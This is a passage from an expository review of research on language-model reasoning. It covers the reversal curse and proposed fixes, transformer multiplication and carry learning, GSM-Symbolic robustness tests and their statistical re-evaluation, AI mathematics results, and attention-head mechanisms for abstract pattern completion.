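| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 percent is partly a result of exact-match scoring, which is harder to satisfy with a description than with a name.

A score of zero can hide gradual progress, as it did in the arithmetic tests, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to the correct name and to a random one. They found no significant difference across 12 fine-tuned models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models showed no sign of having learned the reverse direction even weakly, whatever their size.

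Evidence from real facts is harder to interpret. GPT-4 correctly named 79 percent of the celebrity parents the researchers asked about, which gave them 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given the parent's name, it named the child 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Llama 1 base models showed a similar gap, so the cause was not just post-training that made GPT-4 reluctant to discuss private people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each pair appeared in GPT-4's training data, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusion from this test tentative.

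### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The same GPT-3 models could reverse the invented facts when the prompt contained them. With three solved examples, the three larger models got every question right, and the smallest got at least 96 percent.

When a fact is in the prompt, both names are there as tokens, and attention can find one from the other. A fact in the weights is closer to a tendency to produce one name after another. The reversal curse is therefore mainly a failure to retrieve what the model has learned. It is still a failure of robustness, because the model can make the inference from any fact in its prompt but does not make it from the facts stored in its weights.

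People also find backward recall harder, for example when reciting the alphabet from Z to A. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no human case in which learning one direction didn't help at all with the other.

### What the loss rewards

Leaving out the linking words, the next-token loss on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" has two parts:

−ln P(Tom Cruise) − ln P(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise's mother is)

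Training on the sentence raises both probabilities. The answer to the question about Pfeiffer's son depends on a third, P(Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is), which does not appear in the loss. It can't be derived with Bayes' rule either, because the rule relates the words of one sentence to each other, and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" is a different sentence. Berglund and colleagues call the weight update "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A, and not on whether the model will later need to predict A from B.

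Web text states many well-known facts in both directions, which hides the reversal curse. But a few names account for most mentions, and the great majority are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the curse would persist even in a model trained on the entire internet.

This explains why the loss does not directly reward learning the reverse direction, but not why networks fail to learn it indirectly. A network that has seen thousands of relations stated both ways could lower its loss by storing each new fact in a form it can recall in either direction. The thirty facts that Berglund and colleagues gave in both orders were meant to encourage this, but they did not help the network reverse the other facts.

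### Order bias or missing knowledge of the relation

One possible reason is that the models don't know that "son" is the inverse of "father". Another is that they know it but cannot get from the later name to the earlier one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two. They trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on descriptions of invented families. Most descriptions stated each relation from both sides, but those of the test families stated it from one side only. If the text says "A is the father of B", two questions are possible:

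| Question | Answer | Requires the inverse relation | Order of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | yes | as in training |
| Who is the father of B? | A | no | opposite |

With suitable training, the networks got more than 95 percent of questions of the first kind right. They did far worse when the order of the names was reversed, even though the second question uses the same word as the text. The gap was about as large for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn, so the problem for these networks was the order of the names.

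The researchers also stated people's jobs in both orders, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", and accuracy was then nearly the same in both directions. But this gave the networks the second direction, so they didn't have to infer it. Describing some families from both sides did not help the networks reverse facts about families described from only one side.

The networks needed many examples to learn the relations themselves. Zhu and colleagues gave them prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with names that had never appeared in training. Accuracy stayed near zero with 2,000 training families and then rose steeply. With 10,000 families, it was 13.5 percent when the text described each family in one way and 95 percent when it described each in ten ways. Zhu and colleagues caution that such short prompts may allow a network to match names without grasping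 the relation. They did not measure the gap between the two directions in a model pretrained on ordinary text.

### The curse as a binding problem

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) traces the order bias to binding, in particular to whether a network treats a person it reads about and a person it names in an answer as the same individual. Wang and Sun first trained standard transformers on invented facts in which a single symbol stood for each person. The networks saw some facts in both directions and others in only one, and had to supply the missing direction. Their mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) was between 0.81 and 0.98. When each person instead had a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0 percent, regardless of the network's depth.

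Wang and Sun suspect two causes. One is that ordinary training does nothing to match the two representations a network forms of the same person. Its lower layers form one by combining the tokens of a name it reads, and its upper layers form the other when it is about to give that name as an answer.

The other suspected cause is that names overlap. Suppose that reading one name activates units α and reading another activates units β. If the loss would push the two people's representations a and b in the directions −g_a and −g_b, one training step with step size η actually changes a by

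Δa = −η(‖α‖² g_a + (α·β) g_b)

With α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so a third of the total weight in the update to Mary Stone comes from a lesson about Mary Cooper. If α and β shared no units, α·β would be zero and each person's record would change independently.

To test the diagnosis, Wang and Sun trained networks to predict the internal representation of the next person instead of the tokens of the name. These networks learned to reverse facts, but less well as they became deeper or as more people shared a name. Giving each name its own storage slot improved their performance considerably. The redesign requires knowing in advance where the network represents people, and each name must belong to only one person, so it is more useful as evidence for the diagnosis than as a solution.

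### The Identity Bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, left the network and the loss alone and added sentences that carry no new information. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of question and answer:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (They repeated this one six times.)
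- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

They then asked for the wife of Bob. Accuracy rose from about zero to about 50 percent.

Their explanation comes from a proof about a one-layer transformer. A simplified version, with one couple and no relation words, shows the idea. Let a table of weights record how strongly each name, once read, supports each answer:

| Name read | Answer Alice | Answer Bob |
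|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

The marriage statement sets the weight from Alice to Bob, and the identity statements set the weights from each person to themselves. Nothing in the data sets x, the weight from Bob to Alice. In the network that Ma and colleagues analyse, training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the rows follow a common pattern. For this table the norm is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is 2.24 at x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The table that training favours therefore includes the reverse fact. Without the identity statements, only the weight from Alice to Bob has to be positive, and x stays at zero.

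The full proof assumes that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite representations, and the result in a real model was more fragile. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. The model also learned a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent with single-token names, such as "34", but only 10 percent with three-token names. This is consistent with Wang and Sun's finding that the failure begins when a model has to combine tokens into a representation of a person.

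### Diffusion language models

If left-to-right prediction causes the curse, a model that predicts in any order should avoid it. A masked diffusion language model is trained to predict randomly hidden tokens in a text from the tokens on both sides. To generate text, it starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several rounds.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained such a model, LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters. They took 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems and asked models for the line after or the line before. The percentages were:

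| Model | Next line | Previous line | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7 | 34.3 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75.9 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 48.8 | 42.4 | 6.4 |

LLaDA's two scores are much closer together, mainly because its forward score is so low. It beat GPT-4o by 8 points in reverse. The test also requires recalling a text, not inverting a relation, so it shows order bias more than a failure to reason about relations.

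He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found that diffusion models can have the curse too. They trained LLaDA further on facts stated in one order, such as "A's parent is B", and then on questions in the same direction. Accuracy on different questions was:

| Question | Parents | Company CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.00 | 83.74 |
| Same direction, different wording | 24.45 | 77.78 |
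| Opposite direction, two wordings | 24.92 and 46.73 | 0.35 and 0.29 |

The CEO results isolate the effect of direction better than the parent results do. The model coped with new wording in the CEO test but failed almost completely in reverse, whereas in the parent test a change of wording alone hurt performance as much as reversal did. However, the question stage trained the model only to fill in B given A, so part of the gap between directions may come from that stage and not from diffusion training.

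Diffusion models usually do better on reversed questions, but predicting from both sides does not by itself explain why. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches a network to fill a blank *before* "is B", whereas the reverse question puts the blank *after* B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this training can still carry over. In a one-layer network, the support that B gives to A is the product α·Y, where Y is the stored strength of the link from B to A and α is the attention paid to B. With relative position encodings, Y is the same wherever the words appear, and only α depends on position. Training on the first blank therefore strengthens a link that can also help fill the second.

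They tested this on short sequences that always had the target before the evidence. On ten-token sequences, a diffusion network got 43.1 percent of reversed cases right and a left-to-right network got none. When the researchers changed only the diffusion network's position encoding, its score ranged from 11.5 percent with learned absolute positions to 99.8 percent with ALiBi, which adjusts attention based on the distance between tokens. As in the copying experiments, how well the network generalized depended on the position encoding.

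### Objective, data and architecture

The next-token objective has no built-in preference for text in its original order over the same text reversed. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues formally that if a corpus were reversed, every set of weights for the original would have a counterpart with the same loss on the reversed text. This assumes that the tokenizer splits reversed text in the mirrored way and that the position encoding can also be mirrored. Sahasrabudhe describes the work as a theoretical position paper without experiments, and suggests that this symmetry partly causes the reversal curse.

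That last step is doubtful, because the reversal curse concerns single facts within a corpus, not whole corpora as the symmetry does. A model trained on reversed text would learn to name Cruise when given Pfeiffer, but would fail in the other direction. A model learns only one direction because it always predicts later words from earlier ones, and its corpus puts one name first.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, showed that a model's ability to answer reversed questions depends heavily on how the training text is arranged. They kept a left-to-right model, Gemma-3 4B, and the next-token loss, but before each fact linking A to B they placed a copy with some words blanked out. When the blank sometimes covered A, the model had to predict A after reading B, and it answered 45.0 percent of reversed questions about fictional celebrities, compared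 with close to zero after ordinary training. When the blank never covered A, the score was 0. The model's internal activity for a fact and its reverse was no more similar than for two unrelated facts, which suggests that it had stored them as separate entries, without a general rule for getting from one to the other.

The Identity Bridge works similarly, since "Alice's husband" stands in for Bob and the answer is Alice. Golovneva and colleagues apply the approach to all the training text by training on each text a second time with the word order reversed and the names kept intact. This gave far better results on reversal tasks than standard training with the same amount of computation.

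Models therefore fail particular questions mainly because of the order of the data, and changing that order is the most dependable remedy. The objective never rewards the missing direction, but a network can still learn it, as Wang and Sun's transformers did when each person was one symbol. How much a network learns about the second direction from the first depends on how it represents names and positions, and so on its architecture and tokenization.

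Scale helps mostly because larger training sets state more facts in both directions, but models can still fail on rare facts stated in only one. A model that reasons in writing may avoid some of these failures. For example, to find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it could list actors and recall each one's mother. That would work only when there are few enough candidates to search.

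## Arithmetic and mathematical problem solving

A model can know who somebody's mother is only if some text said so. Most products of two large numbers have never appeared in any text, so a model has to work them out. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, 100 problems of each kind. It got these percentages right:

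| Digits in each number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Multiplication | 99 | 82 | 43 | 13 | 5 |

As with GPT-3's sums, accuracy on multiplication fell far faster with length than it would for somebody who had mastered the procedure.

### Columns and carries

Long multiplication goes column by column from the right. Call the digits of the first number a_0, a_1 and so on, counting from the right, and those of the second number b_0, b_1 and so on. For column k:

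s_k = the sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k

t_k = s_k + r_(k−1)

c_k = t_k mod 10

r_k = t_k / 10, rounded down

The total of the column is t_k, its last digit c_k goes into the answer, and the rest, r_k, is the carry into the next column. No carry enters the first column. For 12 × 34, a_0 is 2, a_1 is 1, b_0 is 4 and b_1 is 3:

| Column | Products | Sum s_k | Carry in | Total t_k | Digit c_k | Carry out |
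|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 × 4 and 2 × 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 408.

The rule for multiplication is the same for any two numbers, but digits of the answer can depend on more of the input as the numbers grow. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of single digits, four in its own column and six that can affect it through carries. Carries are also larger than in addition. Adding two numbers never carries more than 1, while the largest carry in 9,999 × 9,999 is 35.

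### Training on answers without working

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with the digits written from right to left and no intermediate steps. On new products, the network got 81 percent of the individual digits right but less than 1 percent of the full answers. Its mistakes clustered in the middle digits. If they had been independent and equally likely in every position, about 19 percent of the eight-digit answers (0.81 to the eighth power) would have been right.

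A network with 12 layers did no better. Bai and colleagues conclude that scaling does not help, but they also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95 percent. Their experiment rules out a modest increase in size as a remedy, but it does not rule out a very large increase.

They then trained the same two-layer design with the working written out. For 12 × 34, the working gives 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the running sum 408. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer were left. This network got 100 percent of 1,000 new products right without writing any steps. Both networks had the same size and loss function, so the other network's failure came from what its training text contained.

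Bai and colleagues compared the two networks by changing one digit of a problem at a time and measuring how much each digit of the answer responded. In the successful network, every answer digit responded to the input digits it depends on, but in the other, the middle digits did not respond to some of them. The successful network also divided the work between its two layers. The first layer combined pairs of input digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and the second collected the results needed for each column. For the third digit from the right, for example, it collected a_2 × b_0, a_1 × b_1 and a_0 × b_2, along with the information needed for the carry.

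The network trained on answers alone first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost, then the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. Partial progress on these digits barely lowers the loss, because a network that has three of the four products in a column and misses the fourth will usually still write the wrong digit. The path-star task had the same difficulty, since tracing back part of the way did not lower the loss.

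Bai and colleagues tested this diagnosis by giving the network a reason to keep track of the column totals. They attached a simple readout to the second layer and added a term to the loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ × (average squared error in predicting t_k)

The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. For 12 × 34, the readout would have to give 8, 10 and 4. With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer network reached 99 percent accuracy without training on written steps. The researchers acknowledge that this works only because they already knew which quantity mattered. The auxiliary loss also goes beyond next-token prediction. Gradually removing the steps keeps the next-token loss but requires someone to write the steps and schedule their removal. Neither experiment tested numbers longer than four digits, so even perfect accuracy would not show that a network can extend the method to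 longer numbers.

### Spaces between the digits

A much smaller change to the data also made multiplication learnable. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million multiplications of four-digit numbers, with no intermediate steps shown. When they wrote the digits next to each other, the model got 1 percent right. When they put a space token between the digits, as in 0 0 1 2 * 0 0 3 4 = 0 0 0 0 0 4 0 8, it got 89 percent right, and two more runs with different random starts reached 80 and 78 percent.

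They think the space helps because a transformer predicts each token from its internal state at the token before. Without spaces, the network has to use its state at one digit both to represent that digit and to work out the next. A space has no content to represent, so the network can use its state there for the calculation. They haven't yet tested other explanations, such as the extra computation that more tokens allow, and they trained the version without spaces only once.

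Their network did use something like the carry. They took two problems with the same column sum but different carries and copied the state at one space from the first problem into the second. If the column sum is 47, for example, a carry of 10 gives a total of 57 and the digit 7, while a carry of 5 gives a total of 52 and the digit 2. For the fourth digit from the right, copying the state changed the digit to match the other problem's carry in up to 84 percent of cases. The effect was weaker for some other columns. Because the column sums matched, the state may hold the column total instead of the carry, but both are intermediate results of long multiplication. The remaining mistakes were almost always off by one, as they would be if the network's carry were slightly too high or too low.

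Satariyan and colleagues also chose their training problems so that those with many carries, which are uncommon among random numbers, appeared often. Web text is not selected this way, and a model trained on it can learn many ways to predict a product approximately.

### Partial heuristics in pretrained models

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, examined how pretrained models go wrong. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four, and asked for the answer at once. Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose, and the wrong answers had a pattern:

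| Model | Products right (%) | Wrong tens digits that were odd or even like the right one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0 | 45.2 |

A wrong digit chosen at random has the same parity as the correct digit about 44 percent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do. The wrong digits of the two Qwen3.5 models and the mathematical Qwen model matched parity more often than that, and Qwen3.5-2B's did so far more often. Its wrong answers were also close to the correct ones, off by 1.1 percent on average. In the two highest columns, 64 and 85 percent of the wrong digits were off by one.

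Such errors suggest that a model can predict several properties of a product without being able to determine the product itself. Suppose a network is given 47 × 36, which is 1,692, and has learned that numbers of about this size multiply to something between 1,650 and 1,750, that 7 × 6 ends in 2, and that the tens digit has to be odd. Only 1,652, 1,672, 1,692, 1,712 and 1,732 fit. A random guess among them would be right one time in five, and every wrong guess would have an odd tens digit and be within 3 percent of the answer. More such cues would narrow the choice, and with enough of them the network would nearly always be right on numbers of familiar size.

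Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by looking inside pretrained models, and called the models' method a "bag of heuristics". According to Satariyan and colleagues, the models relied on units that respond to numbers in particular ranges, and had no part dedicated to passing carries along. Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict with their own result, because nothing in the pretraining data had forced the models to learn a systematic carry. A bag of heuristics explains GPT-4's multiplication scores better than a learned rule applied with some noise. It also fits what Qiu and colleagues saw when they trained small transformers on five-digit addition. The models learned the units digit, which needs no carry, first, and were slowest and most erratic in learning sums where one carry causes another.

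In all these results, the models gave answers without writing out intermediate steps. When Satariyan and colleagues let their network write them out, it got everything right after 13,000 training steps. Models can usually write out their steps on word problems, so these problems test whether a model can set up a calculation as well as carry it out.

### GSM-Symbolic

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which tests whether models that solve GSM8K problems can still solve them after the details change. They took 100 questions and turned each into a template whose names and numbers could vary. An invented question shows the method:

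- **Original:** Mira buys 4 trays of 6 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left? (19)
- **Template:** *Name* buys *x* trays of *y* eggs and breaks *z*. How many are left? (x × y − z)
- **New version:** Tomas buys 7 trays of 12 eggs and breaks 9. How many are left? (75)

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each of 100 questions, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models. The models were consistently less accurate on the new versions than on the originals. A model that applied a rule such as x × y − z to any values should do equally well on both, so they concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

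Other versions of the questions add clauses that make them harder, or a clause that sounds relevant but is not, such as "3 of the eggs are brown". A model that subtracts 3 has used the number without accounting for its meaning. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that one such irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65 percent.

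### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the open models and found the case much weaker than it had looked. With only 100 original questions, a model that gets 85 right has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The 50 versions of each question also aren't independent evidence, since a model that misreads one will probably misread most of the others.

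They therefore modelled the chance p that a model answers correctly as

log(p / (1 − p)) = u_q + β × v

where u_q is the difficulty of question q, and v is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version. If β is negative, new versions are harder. They refitted this 2,000 times for each model, each time on a random redraw of the 100 questions, to see how often β could have come out on the other side of zero. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. That count comes before any correction for running 20 tests, which would produce about one false alarm by chance.

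The new versions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the load of a question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The original egg question has a load of 2.1 (log 4 + log 6 + log 5), and the new version has 2.9. Once they took this load into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

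The remaining drops seemed to have different causes in different models. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, did worse on the new versions when it answered in prose, but not when it wrote a short Python function and an interpreter did the arithmetic. Gemma-2b, from Google, no longer had a significant drop when the solved examples in the prompt listed what was given and what to find under separate headings, which suggests that it had been mixing up which number belonged to what. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from training. They present these explanations as hypotheses that would have to be checked by looking inside the models.

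Their criticism is sound, but a drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and 100 questions give the test little power to detect a drop of a few points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported drops in model after model, and if these were due to chance, about half the models should have improved. However, every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those were easier than the new versions, because they used smaller numbers or had leaked into the training data, all the scores would fall together.

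Długosz and colleagues also hold that trouble with larger numbers should not count as a failure of reasoning. Whether it does depends on the definition of reasoning. A model that writes down 7 × 12 − 9 and gets 73 has set the problem up correctly, and a calculator would fix the arithmetic. But multiplication is itself a rule over variables, and a model whose multiplication gets worse with larger numbers does not apply that rule robustly. GSM-Symbolic is better read as evidence that many models could find the right formula and some had trouble computing the answer. The re-evaluation left out the added clauses, so it does not challenge the largest drops in the original study. It covered only models with under 30 billion parameters, all from the original 2024 list.

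### Graded changes to the same 100 problems

In August 2026 Golsefid returned to the 100 questions, leaving the numbers alone and changing everything around them. A language model generated the altered versions, and automatic checks rejected those that changed the meaning, which left 4,473 tests in seven families with up to five levels of severity. The four models were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 mini, all from 2024 or 2025. The table gives accuracy in percent on most of the families, weighted so that answers count for more when the text changed more:

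| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra text on the same topic | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

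The accuracy of the two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely changed with new wording, noise or padding. Golsefid also recorded the level at which each model "collapsed", meaning that its accuracy fell below 80 percent of its own starting score (a threshold of 78.4 percent for o4-mini). GPT-4o mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences, while the two stronger models never collapsed on changes that only reworded, reformatted or padded the question. The older finding that an irrelevant clause sharply lowers a model's accuracy therefore held for some models of this generation but not for the best.

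Accuracy collapsed for all four models when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore the task. This tests which instructions a model follows, not whether it can do the sum. The seventh family consisted of questions with no answer, such as one in which Mira has 24 eggs and gives away 30. Phi-4 mini flagged 47 percent of these impossible premises, although it was the weakest at the sums. The other three models flagged only 7 or 8 percent, and otherwise did the arithmetic and gave a number. Results were similar in Ishraq and colleagues' competition on olympiad problems, where contradictory premises lowered performance far more than rewording did.

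At the highest severity level, accuracy across all the families combined fell to 65 percent for o4-mini and to between 41 and 46 percent for the others. These figures exaggerate the loss of mathematical ability, because all the impossible questions are at that level. Golsefid kept the numbers fixed, so her study did not test whether the models could handle larger ones.

### Perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad

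Olympiad problems are new every year, so a system can't score well by remembering the answers. The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, for a total of 42. In 2025 the best AI systems, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, scored 35 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). At the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, systems from Huawei and from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social app RedNote, both scored 42, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

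Huawei's system was more than a language model. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes an agent built for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It translated each problem from ordinary language into a formal representation, checked intermediate results, backtracked when they failed, and called outside tools for algebra and geometric drawings. These parts address the weaknesses that arithmetic tests reveal, because a program does the exact calculation and the agent can catch a wrong step and go back.

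### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how precisely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released his proof on November 20, 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks its 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

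A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers confirmed that the standard formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, and that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement. They also ran the proof through several independent checking programs, two of which come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false theorem.

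*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's own account of the work. Alpöge writes that he chose the line of attack, which was to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided the work to the right analogue of that setting, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He gives one example that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. The argument needed a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, each doing the work of one step in an older proof of a related theorem, and Claude suggested that the chain's length should be the square root of X for a sum over the numbers up to X. His timeline runs 41 days, from an OpenAI result of October 6 to the finished proof on November 16.

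A chain this long is hard to explain as recall, since the argument was new. It also contrasts sharply with the errors in 47 × 36. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes the "intellectual whiplash" of reading about the collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking* and then about olympiad gold medals. The results differ partly because the two kinds of test allow different amounts of help.

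### Proof checkers, many attempts and people

A proof checker such as Lean makes an unreliable reasoner much more useful. Suppose a model proves a given lemma correctly in only 2 percent of its attempts. Without a way to tell good attempts from bad, the model is nearly useless. If Lean rejects every bad attempt and the model makes 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^300, or 99.8 percent. Checking is also essential for long proofs. Even if a model got 99.99 percent of lines right, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 1,700 mistakes.

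But a checker only filters the model's attempts. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a lemma on each attempt, 300 attempts will almost certainly all fail. The guess about the chain of theta lifts also had to come from the model.

Running many agents is another way to make more attempts at a problem. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The amount of human guidance varied more. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a comparison from *Quanta Magazine* between Alpöge's months of expert work with Claude and a batch of results that OpenAI published in October, most of which came from a single prompt, with no mathematician steering the model from step to step. Torres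 puts the batch at 377 results and Williams puts it at 706.

None of these systems relied on next-token training alone, even if "alone" allows for prompts and written steps. Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models were also trained with reinforcement learning, and Huawei's agent had tools. All of these results are consistent with the view that prediction must be combined with something else.

The results may also be weaker evidence of general reasoning than the difficulty of the problems suggests. Williams, like Marcus, raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

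In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open question in geometry. This result comes closest to a model working by itself. Pavlus reports that the model, which OpenAI calls a general-purpose reasoning model, did this in one shot. A single attempt rules out two of the usual explanations, expert steering and thousands of tries. But the model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how much it learned from text and how much from reward.

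## Symbolic structure inside trained networks

A network could complete the pattern A-B-A correctly without representing "the first item" in a way that works for any item. To test whether it has such a representation, researchers change part of its internal activity and check whether its output changes as the A-B-A rule predicts.

### Three stages in completing A-B-A

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, began with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, all made from randomly chosen tokens. In one prompt, *iac ilege iac*, *ptest yi ptest*, *ks ixe*, the rule is ABA, so the next token is *ks*. If the rule were ABB, it would be *ixe*. The tokens have no usual association with each other, so word statistics don't help. Llama got 95 percent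 of these problems right.

The model has 5,120 attention heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. A head passes information from earlier tokens to a later one. It compares a query, computed at the later token, with a key at each earlier token, and passes on a value from the tokens whose keys match best. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that together solve the problem:

| Heads | Layers | What they do | In the example |
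|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | early | match the third token of each example with the equal token before it, and pass on mainly that token's position, not its identity | label the second *iac* and the second *ptest* as A |
| Symbolic induction heads | middle | collect the labels that ended the earlier examples and predict the next label | predict A |
| Retrieval heads | late | find the token that has the predicted label in the current example | output *ks* |

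Ordinary induction heads don't help here because *ks ixe* has not occurred before. Symbolic induction heads continue a repeated string of labels instead of tokens. The label A then points to where *ks* is stored. A head's score as one kind of induction head barely correlated with its score as the other (0.11), so the two kinds are almost entirely separate sets of heads.

### Patching and removing heads

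The main test used pairs of prompts like these:

| Rule | Two examples | Start of the third | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The examples end with the same tokens in both prompts, and the right answer is the same. Only the labels differ, because the last *iac* is an A in the ABA prompt and a B in the ABB prompt. Yang and colleagues copied the output of the symbol abstraction heads at those final tokens from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt, a technique called patching. This would change nothing if the heads carried only the tokens' identities. If they carried the labels, the model should treat the examples as ABB and favour *ixe*. Its output did shift towards *ixe*. Patching the symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt had the same effect.

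The researchers also switched off heads, starting with those that mattered most in the patching test. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three groups. When they instead removed the least important heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to reduce the probability as much.

They then repeated the patching tests on 12 more models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All except the GPT-2 models solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had the three groups in the same order. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

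The labels were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still carried some information about the particular tokens. But a classifier that learned to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98 percent accurate on entirely different tokens, so some part of the activity represented the rule independently of the tokens.

The three stages also appeared in letter-string and word analogies. In the word analogies, however, the heads that mattered for one relation often differed from those that mattered for another, and some correlations were negative. The models seem to have learned a similar method several times rather than one procedure that they reuse.

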